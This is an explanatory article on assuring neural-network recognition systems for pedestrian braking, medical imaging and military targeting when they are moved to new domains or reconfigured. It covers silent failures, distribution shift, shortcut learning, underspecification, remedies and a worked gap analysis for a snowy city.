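# Assuring recognition systems in new operating domains and after configuration changes

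## What recognition systems do and how they fail without warning

A recognition system turns sensor data into a judgement about what is there, such as a pedestrian in front of a car, a tumour in a scan or a hostile missile heading for a city. Most current systems do this with a neural network, a program whose internal settings (its weights) come from training on many labelled examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Cars, hospitals and air-defence batteries already rely on such systems, and aviation firms are developing them for aircraft.

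Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Recognition systems are hard to assure because they can lose much of their accuracy while every part keeps running. A new location, a change in the weather, a software update or a different camera can each cause this loss, and the screen may look the same as before.

### From sensor to action

The recogniser is the whole chain from sensor to decision, of which the neural network is only one part. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one such chain in unusual detail. SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a real car.

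In SMIRK, the chain starts with a radar and a forward-facing camera that produces images of 752 by 480 pixels. When the radar detects an object, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes on the latest camera image. Most recognisers then preprocess the image, which might mean resizing it or evening out its brightness to match the form used in training. SMIRK skips this normalisation because its simulator gives all images the same characteristics, which real cameras do not.

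The image then enters YOLOv5s, a network with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters. The network draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK reports a detection when the score is above its operating threshold of 0.448.

Before the system brakes for a reported pedestrian, a separate network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few written rules reject absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the brake module applies full braking power.

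SMIRK acts without human approval. In other settings a person makes the final decision, and some systems allow both. A Patriot missile battery's radar feeds a control station that manages the launches. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the manufacturer's description of "automated operations" that a human can override.

### Where to put the threshold

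Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a recogniser performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true targets it detects, and specificity is the share of non-targets it correctly ignores. The counts below are invented and assume a set of 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian.

| Threshold | Pedestrians detected | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Empty images passed over | Sensitivity | Specificity |
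|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.70 | 80 | 20 | 9 | 891 | 80% | 99% |

The model is the same in both rows. Raising the threshold removes 36 false alarms but doubles the number of missed pedestrians, the error that can kill people. Overall accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, still rises from 94.5% to 97.1%, because empty images outnumber those with pedestrians nine to one. A recogniser that never reported anything would reach 90%.

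The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of error can cause. Borg and colleagues considered two hazards for SMIRK. If it misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may well die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone or an animal that the recogniser takes for a person, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team therefore set a limit on false alarms of at most one per thousand images, and chose the threshold, 0.448, that met this limit on 27,843 images set aside for validation. That value reflects a judgement about acceptable error, made on one set of images with one version of the model.

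Specificity has no natural meaning for a detector that draws boxes, because any image contains countless regions without a pedestrian and it makes no sense to count them all as correct rejections. The SMIRK team therefore counted false alarms per image. They accepted a predicted box only if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Under this rule, a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian counts as a false alarm, although braking would be the right thing to do. The model's scores can differ from outcomes on the road in this way, which is a reason to test the whole chain as well as the network.

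### Wrong with high confidence

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the news site Defense One, reports on a test of an experimental target-recognition program that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Simpson was then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. At first the program worked with a slanting view of one surface-to-surface missile. It then received input from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence in its answers was 90%.

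An analyst who trusted that confidence would have expected about ten errors in 100 answers, but about 75 would have been wrong.

This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output with no error message, fault code or drop in stated confidence. The evidence for this case is thin, because it rests on an official's spoken remark and searches found no published test report. Nobody outside the programme knows how many images the test used, what counted as accurate or how the program computed its confidence. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the remark doesn't show which change caused the failure. Defense One described only a test, but a later Air Force Times article places the 25% figure "in real conditions".

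Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defense One linked the case to what the researcher and former Navy aviator Missy Cummings calls brittle AI, meaning algorithms that cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She says this brittleness comes from having too many training images taken from one vantage point. Armed forces are poorly placed to correct it, since they may have many overhead images of a missile and almost none from other angles.

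Better-documented evidence comes from medicine. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) defined a silent failure as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score, and measured how often nine ways of computing confidence let such failures through. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They set aside the least confident cases one at a time, recorded the error rate among the remaining cases at each step, and averaged those rates. The average is low when incorrect predictions have low confidence scores, because they are then set aside early.

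On skin lesions from the same sources as the training data, the standard confidence score had an average error of about 0.5%. On sub-types of lesion missing from the training data, the error was 49.3%, about what a coin toss between benign and malignant would give. The best of the nine methods reduced it to 45.5%. On the microscope images, artificial corruptions such as blur and noise raised the standard score's average error from 13.3% to 55.6%. On chest X-rays, the increase from using an unfamiliar source was smaller, from 15.3% to 23.1%. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably prevent silent failures.

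Recognition systems can fail without warning partly because of how their confidence score is usually calculated. The network's last step, softmax, converts its raw outputs into shares that add up to one across its known classes, and the largest share serves as the confidence score. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), a team at the car-parts supplier Bosch, point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that these shares are not probabilities of being right. The calculation assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. A network with only the classes "car" and "pedestrian" must divide all its confidence between the two, even when the object is a cow.

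Engineers can calibrate the confidence scores by adjusting them until answers with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Even if calibration is perfect, one in ten of those answers is still wrong. Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration degrades on data unlike the training data, which is where a user would want reliable scores.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, add a geometric explanation. One common image classifier describes each image with 768 internal features, which softmax confidence reduces to a single number. Small changes in the features affect that number along only one direction out of 768. An image can therefore become quite untypical of its predicted class while the confidence hardly changes. Shin and Kim propose an additional check on the other directions, and report that it matched or improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones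 in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains can be tiny, though (0.42 percentage points for one version of a model and 0.08 for another), and the problem remains unsolved.

### Broken parts and inadequate functions

Engineers have long experience with components that break, such as a camera that stops sending images or a memory chip that corrupts a value. In the car industry, the standard ISO 26262 covers such malfunctions under the name of functional safety. According to its scope statement, the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of the electronics (ISO, 2018), so it does not cover how well a recogniser works when nothing has broken.

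A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this gap. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in the performance. SMIRK could miss a person for either reason without any part malfunctioning. Its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so failing to detect a person lying on the road would be an insufficiency of specification. If it missed a pedestrian standing in plain view, that would be an insufficiency of performance.

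Abrecht and colleagues trace how such an insufficiency leads to an accident, using the example of a new type of road sign that requires drivers to stop. The network was never trained on similar signs, but this weakness goes unnoticed at least until the car meets one. The sign then triggers a wrong output, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, the car stops and nobody learns of the weakness, so a clean driving record can hide many such errors.

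Self-tests, fault codes and duplicate electronics protect well against broken parts, but they do little when a recogniser makes errors while running exactly as built, because there is no malfunction to detect. The Air Force program seems to be such a case, since nothing in Simpson's account suggests that any component had failed.

### Two routes to the same failure

A recogniser with no faults can become inadequate because the world around it changes. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector will generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Seasons and changing clothing fashions also make the system's surroundings differ from its training data, and moving the system to another country does so immediately.

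A recognition system can also become inadequate because somebody changes its configuration, which is every item whose change can alter the output: weights, threshold, preprocessing, hardware, firmware, maps and connected software. A different camera, or different processing in the same camera, gives the network different pixel patterns even if the street is the same. The network receives only these pixel values, which may not be enough to tell a new lens from a new climate. Changing the weights leaves the input the same but alters the scores, so the threshold of 0.448 that suited one trained version of SMIRK's model may not suit the next.

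The Air Force test combined both kinds of change, with a new sensor and a new viewing angle. An ageing sensor is harder to classify, because the configuration is unchanged on paper but the camera no longer behaves quite as it did when it passed the test. Changes in the world come without notice, whereas configuration changes usually have an owner and a date, so an organisation can insist on a test before each one.

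### What a test score covers

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as types of road, weather and times of day, for which the developer designed the system and claims it is safe. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which people actually use the system, and it may differ from the ODD.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. One requirement is 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. A buyer could not infer from even a perfect result against that requirement how SMIRK would perform at dusk, in rain or when two people cross together. The tests for ghost braking used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids because those shapes were available in the simulator. Passing them is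 weak evidence of how SMIRK would respond to a deer, and Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such negative examples among their main lessons.

The point is easier to see in symbols. Write *c* for the configuration, *D* for the domain, and *f* for the recogniser that *c* defines. The accuracy in question is then

*A*(*c*, *D*) = the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*, for an input *x* with true label *y* drawn at random from *D*.

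A test estimates this quantity from a sample. With 1,000 independent images and a measured accuracy of 93%, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way, and with a million images it shrinks to about 0.05. These margins apply only to the pair of *c* and *D* that was tested. Replacing the camera or moving to another city creates a new quantity that the old test did not sample, and adding more test images of the old kind does not help. According to Abrecht and colleagues, nobody can accurately estimate performance in the field when the test data do not match the target domain.

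The medical results show that the best method at one site may not be the best at another. When Bungert and colleagues held back one hospital's skin images as the unfamiliar site, one confidence method beat all the others. When they held back a different hospital's images, that method no longer did best. A buyer who had seen only the first result would have had good reason to choose that method, but it might have been the wrong choice.

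An old score can still be useful after a change if someone argues why it should carry over and checks that argument with new data. Both usually go in the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. The safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recogniser alone draws on 34 documents, datasets and test results, even though its domain is limited to one pedestrian in good weather.

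## Why accuracy falls in a new environment

A recogniser's accuracy can fall when the domain *D* changes, even if the configuration *c* stays the same. Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to build a recogniser and the data it processes in use. Sorting shifts by which probabilities change helps developers choose a correction, because one that works for one kind of shift can be useless for another.

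### Three kinds of shift

Write *x* for an input, such as an X-ray, and *y* for its correct label, such as "pneumonia". A domain is then a joint probability distribution over the two, which factors in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the probability of each label given the input, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A perfect recogniser would lose no accuracy, because the correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but a real one has only learned to separate the classes for the kinds of image it had enough examples of.

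In a label shift, or prevalence shift, the frequency of each class, *p*(*y*), changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, *p*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. If pneumonia looked the same on X-rays from all three institutions, this difference in prevalence would be a pure label shift.

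The institutions also labelled X-rays differently. Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as positive whenever a radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two institutions used. The same film could therefore be labelled as pneumonia in one dataset and as no pneumonia in another. This is a concept shift, in which *p*(*y* | *x*) changes while *p*(*x*) stays the same. Even a recogniser that was perfect under the old definition would make errors under the new one, and unlabelled images would not reveal them, however many there were.

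Most real moves combine several of these. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. A new environment can also be the same place at a later time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution, the second from almost a year later. The classifier's AUC, a measure of how well its scores rank sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

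### When the target is rare

Sensitivity depends only on what targets look like, and specificity only on what non-targets look like. A pure label shift therefore changes neither, but it can greatly change how likely a positive result is to be correct. The table shows results for the recogniser from the earlier threshold example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, on 100,000 images at three levels of prevalence.

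| Images with a target | Number of targets | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

In general, with prevalence π, the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

When targets are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If 98 of every 100 alarms are false, an operator may well stop responding to alarms, even though the recogniser performs exactly as it did in the test.

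Zech and colleagues took a model trained at the NIH and set its threshold separately for the NIH and Mount Sinai, so that it caught 95% of pneumonia cases at each. Specificity was poor at both sites, at 25% on the NIH's X-rays and 21% on Mount Sinai's. But a positive result was correct 1.5% of the time at the NIH and 40% of the time at Mount Sinai. Anyone who compared the sites on this last measure would have concluded that the model worked far better at Mount Sinai, although it ranked patients slightly worse there.

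### Cars of the wrong size

Rarity affects how far an answer can be trusted, but other differences between environments make the answers themselves less accurate. One that few people would think to check is the size of ordinary objects. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. They trained the same detector separately on five public driving datasets and tested every version on all five. One dataset, KITTI, was collected around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. Another, from the robotaxi company Waymo, covered Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

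The measure was average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more cars and draws fewer false boxes. As with SMIRK, a box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true box by enough, but the overlap was measured by volume instead of area and the limit was 70% instead of half. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's test scenes, the version trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3%, while the version trained on German data scored 11.9%. The German-trained version had scored 82.5% on scenes from Germany.

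To find the cause, the team relaxed the overlap rule on the German scenes. Detectors trained in other countries then did about as well as the local one, so they were finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes around them. When the team changed each box to the car's true size, without moving or turning it, the German-trained detector's score on Waymo's scenes rose from 11.9% to 77.1%.

Lidar usually reaches only the near side of a car, so the detector infers the rest from the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a Ford pick-up about five metres long, and in Germany it was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. The correct box for the same near-side measurements can therefore be longer in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe, so *p*(*y* | *x*) changes as well as *p*(*x*).

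When accuracy fell to 11.9%, the detector still found other cars but misjudged how far they extended, which is dangerous for a system that must decide whether there is room to pass. The datasets also differed in more than car size. A detector trained on sparser lidar data from Boston and Singapore reached only 63.9% on the German scenes after the same correction, compared with 82.5% for the local detector.

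### Familiar animals in unfamiliar scenery

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) isolated the effect of location by holding the region and the species constant. Their 57,868 images came from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement) in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the locations, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations and on images from nine locations not used in training.

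With whole images as input, the error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. Cropping each image to a hand-drawn box around the animal, which cut out rocks and bushes the classifier may have been relying on, lowered the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. But the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also varied from site to site. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so a label shift probably wasn't the cause.

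Detecting an animal transferred to new locations better than identifying it did. Average precision for detection was about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones, and the gap nearly disappeared when the detector could use several frames from the same burst. A recogniser may therefore keep one function in a new domain while losing another.

### The hospital's signature

Scenery is an example of a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides an input with label *y* into core features *k* and shortcut features *s*. Between training and use, *p*(*k* | *y*) stays the same but *p*(*s* | *y*) changes. For example, bobcats have the same ears in a new location, but the hillside that was behind them in the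 training images is no longer there.

In medicine, a network can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its AUC, which here is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

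The AUC on the home hospitals' combined X-rays was itself inflated. On new X-rays from Mount Sinai alone the AUC was 0.805, and from the NIH alone 0.733. The model did better on the mixture because it could tell the two hospitals apart, and pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Networks can easily identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. A separate network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Part of the signal came from a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the source.

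The most convincing part of the study is an experiment that varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The team assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall prevalence at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH in training | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

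A difference in prevalence between the training sites raised the score on data from those sites and lowered the score on outside data. Someone choosing between these two models by their scores at the training sites would have picked the one that performed worse in Indiana.

Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Accuracy fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between home and outside data. With so few cases, the other two are only weak evidence that accuracy did not fall.

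A network can learn shortcuts even from one hospital's data. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error, so it could use the department as a clue to pneumonia. Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so testing there does not reveal them. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapse may do well on old X-rays from any hospital, but miss a collapsed lung in a new emergency patient who has no tube yet.

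### Equal at home, different elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways. Shortcuts alone would not explain this. A training process is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on the home test. Which one the developer gets depends on choices that seem harmless, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

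In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, changing only the random seed. All 50 were about 75.9% accurate on the original test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the original images did not usefully predict which copies would be most accurate on such corrupted images.

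Copies with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, the copies had similar accuracy, but any two of them disagreed on about half of the images. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, they disagreed on about a quarter.

The same thing happened with a model for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the extra variation (one-sided *p* = 0.007).

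A test in the home environment can't distinguish between the candidate models, because all of them pass it by definition. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests on the conditions that matter in use, such as a new camera or a particular group of patients. A developer who repeats the training with the same data and code therefore also has a new model to assess.

### Why the confidence score doesn't fall

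These mechanisms do not necessarily make a network less confident. If it has learned to treat a metal token as a sign of disease, a clear image of the token raises the score, whatever the lungs look like. Beery and colleagues show a bobcat that their classifier labelled a cat in three successive frames, with an average confidence of 0.82, and another bobcat that it labelled a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but they came from cameras in the region where the classifier had trained.

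Calibrating the scores in the original environment only partly solves the problem. D'Amour and colleagues compared two versions of the eye-disease model whose calibration was almost identical on four familiar types of camera but clearly different on a fifth, unfamiliar type. A successful calibration check in the original environment therefore does not show which of two versions will remain reliable in a new one.

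A label shift alone can ruin calibration. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has the disease equal the prior odds times the strength of the evidence in the image. Suppose a score of 90% is correct at a hospital where 34% of X-rays show pneumonia. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are about 50 times lower, so the same image should give a probability of about 15%. The network will still report 90% because its weights reflect the 34% prevalence.

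A simple formula can correct this error if the new prevalence is known and nothing else has changed. No comparable formula exists for errors caused by an unfamiliar camera or by a learned shortcut that no longer works.

### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

Despite underspecification, home scores are an informative guide to accuracy in other places for many shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy at home against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line.

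The line explained 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing world region, and over 99% on several remakes of standard photograph collections. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

Accuracy still falls in the new domain, often by a lot, so the line is not the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal. But the home score predicts the size of the fall, and the better model at home tends to be the better one elsewhere. The position of the line can't be worked out from a single home score, so somebody has to find it by testing several models on labelled data from the new domain.

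There are serious exceptions. One task was to find tumour tissue on slides from a hospital outside the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise, and for the same wildlife data when they divided it differently into training and test sets.

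Models that are more accurate in their original environment can even be less accurate in a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Hospital datasets with automatically generated labels seem to be at some risk.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different home accuracies, whereas the copies D'Amour and colleagues compared were within a fraction of a point of each other. A home test can therefore rule out a poor model, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between two good ones, which is what a buyer usually has to do.

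*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate the loss of accuracy without local labels. When models' accuracies in the old and new environments fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to do so too, and measuring agreement requires no labels. But the method shares the original finding's weakness and is least dependable in cases like the tumour slides.

### What larger pretrained models have changed

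The experiments described so far date largely from 2018 to 2021, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of current products. Developers now often start with a large model trained on an enormous collection of images, or of images paired with text (a vision-language model), and adapt it to their task. Because this training covers a wider range of scenes, fewer new environments should differ greatly from the training data.

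Early results supported this only in part. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with a larger classifier first trained on some 300 million images. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary photographs to 55.5% on pixelated ones, much less than the standard classifier's fall from 75.9% to 19.7%. But 30 copies with different random choices in the final training still diverged when the team reduced the images' contrast. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

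Miller and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining depended on the task. For wildlife images from new cameras, the line relating accuracy in the original environment to accuracy in the new one was different for pretrained models and models trained from scratch. For satellite images, both kinds of model followed the same line, so the pretrained models' advantage in the new environment was no larger than their advantage in the original one would predict. For tumour slides, pretraining did not make accuracy at a new hospital more predictable.

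Papers from 2026 still treat the problem as open. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on shortcuts as quite common across benchmarks and notes that high average accuracy can hide unacceptable results for some groups. *WildIng* (2026) introduces a model designed specifically to handle changes of region. Its evaluation pairs images from the African savanna with Beery and colleagues' images from the American Southwest, which is a much bigger change than a new camera in the same desert.

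None of this shows how much of the gap remains today, and the answer probably varies by field, as it did in 2021. The web has far more photographs of streets and pets than lidar scans or X-rays from small clinics. Old benchmarks are also becoming harder to use as evidence. Beery's images have been public since 2018, so a model that learned from web data may have been trained on them. A supplier who says that a large pretrained model has solved the problem should be able to show results on recent data from the buyer's own domain.

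### What the remedies need and how far they have worked

Developers can try to reduce the loss of accuracy by changing how they train the model or by adapting it to the new site. The figures below come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies across fields. The car percentages are again for the German-trained detector on Waymo's scenes, which scored 11.9% before any remedy, compared with 85.3% for a locally trained detector.

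| Remedy | What it needs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | Labelled data from many sites | AUC in Indiana of 0.815 after training on two hospitals, against 0.725 and 0.756 after training on one (Zech and colleagues) |
| Synthetic variation | Knowledge of what will vary | Less spread between models at a new hospital, but not eliminated (Miller and colleagues) |
| Adaptation without local labels | Unlabelled local images, or local statistics | No gain for wildlife (Beery and colleagues); 53.3% for cars (Wang and colleagues) |
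| Fine-tuning with local labels | A small labelled local sample | 70.9% for cars with ten labelled scenes (Wang and colleagues) |

Broader training data is the obvious remedy, though its variety matters more than its volume. When Beery and colleagues used all the images from their ten training locations instead of half, accuracy on cropped images from new locations rose only from 83.0% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although the team expected far more locations to help. The gain in Indiana from adding a second hospital is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The prevalence experiment showed that pooling data can do harm if disease is much more common at one site than another, because the network learns to recognise the site.

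Synthetic variation means altering training images, such as their colour, brightness or orientation, so that the network stops relying on those properties. It is cheap and needs nothing from the new site, but it covers only the changes someone anticipated. Hodge and colleagues describe generative models as promising for filling gaps in a dataset, including cases near the edge of the operational design domain that are too expensive or dangerous to collect. Generated images still depend on what the generator learned.

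One family of methods uses unlabelled local images, which are usually easy to obtain, to make the network's internal features similar across sites. A second network is trained to predict the site from those features, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Beery and colleagues extended this method to their many locations and saw no improvement. The method is also risky when disease prevalence differs between sites, because some of the differences it removes may be signs of the disease.

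Wang and colleagues did much better using a single fact about the new location, the difference in average car size between the two countries. They resized the cars in the German training scenes by that difference and trained the detector further on the result. They didn't need to label any American scenes, and the averages could come from sales or registration data. This worked because the team had first found out what was wrong. A cruder version, which added the size difference to every predicted box, reached only 16.2%. When the detector was trained on Waymo's data and tested on German data, the cruder version cut the score from 13.1% to 3.9%.

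Labelled local data helped most in the car experiments. With ten labelled scenes, the German-trained detector improved by about 20 percentage points on average across the other datasets. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes a similar approach for wildlife, combining a general animal detector that works across regions with a species classifier trained on a small set of labelled local images.

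Small samples make a repaired model look better than it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for removing shortcuts and found that scores on the data used to select a model significantly overestimated its final test performance. If a rare group has only two examples in the selection data, a developer who tries enough settings will find one that gets both right by luck. Developers therefore need to keep some of the local labels out of both training and selection, and use them to test the adapted recogniser, which is by then a new configuration.

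## Describing the operating domain and comparing a new one with it

Before a recogniser is used in a new place, someone can write down how that place differs from those where the developer tested it. This gap analysis costs little compared with road tests or clinical trials because it draws mostly on existing records and local knowledge. It shows which parts of the new domain the existing evidence covers, and which parts need new evidence or a ban on use.

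### Listing the attributes

Published taxonomies provide a starting list for road vehicles. The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) divide a driving domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is the fixed surroundings, such as road types and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather and light, and dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. A United Nations framework for automated vehicles has a shorter minimum list: road types, geographic area, speed range, weather, time of day and any other constraints.

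A taxonomy helps a team remember tunnels and fog. But road taxonomies mainly describe the surroundings of a vehicle, and a recogniser's accuracy depends on other things too, so the team should add at least these:

- **Sensor model and firmware.** The eye-disease classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.
- **Viewing angle.** The Air Force's missile recogniser had learned from a slanting view and then received images from almost straight above.
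- **Population.** This means the people or objects the recogniser has to recognise. American cars were too long for a detector trained in Germany.
- **Prevalence.** If targets are rarer at the new site, a larger share of alarms will be false.

Hospitals need a line for the labelling rule as well, since Mount Sinai counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia and other institutions did not.

Even the time since the last restart can matter. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register's *Patriot missile* reprints parts of the US government auditors' report. The battery's tracking calculation became less accurate the longer its computer ran, and the computer had been running for over 100 hours. Nobody had expected Patriots to run continuously for long periods. Israeli data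 had shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours, and the Army corrected the software, but the new version did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

### Marking what the evidence covers

The team then marks each attribute of the new site as covered, partly covered or not covered. "Covered" should mean that someone can produce test results for that condition from the configuration now in use. A supplier's statement that the system "supports" night driving is a claim about design and isn't enough without those results. Results from an earlier camera or earlier weights justify "partly covered" at most.

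The team needs to decide how to handle each attribute that isn't fully covered. It can exclude conditions that are rare and easy to notice, and collect data on conditions that are common but scarce in the training set. If there is good reason to expect the old accuracy to carry over, it can go straight to a test.

The table gives an invented example. A developer has tested a camera-based pedestrian detector in a dry city and wants to use it on the same model of car in a city with snowy winters.

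| Attribute | Evidence from the dry city | The snowy city | Mark | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | Tests on the same types of street | Ploughed snow narrows lanes, and people walk in the road | Partly covered | Test |
| Light | Results by day and night | Low sun, glare from snow | Partly covered | Collect data, then test |
| Falling snow | None | About 40 days a year | Not covered | Exclude for now |
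| Snow on the ground | None | About 90 days a year | Not covered | Collect data, then test |
| Pedestrians | Mostly in light clothing | Hoods, long coats, sledges | Partly covered | Collect data, then test |
| Camera and firmware | Same versions | Same versions, but ice can form on the lens cover | Partly covered | Test |
| Camera height and angle | Same mounting | Same mounting | Covered | Keep the evidence |
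| Images with a pedestrian | 10% | 3% in winter | Partly covered | Recalculate |

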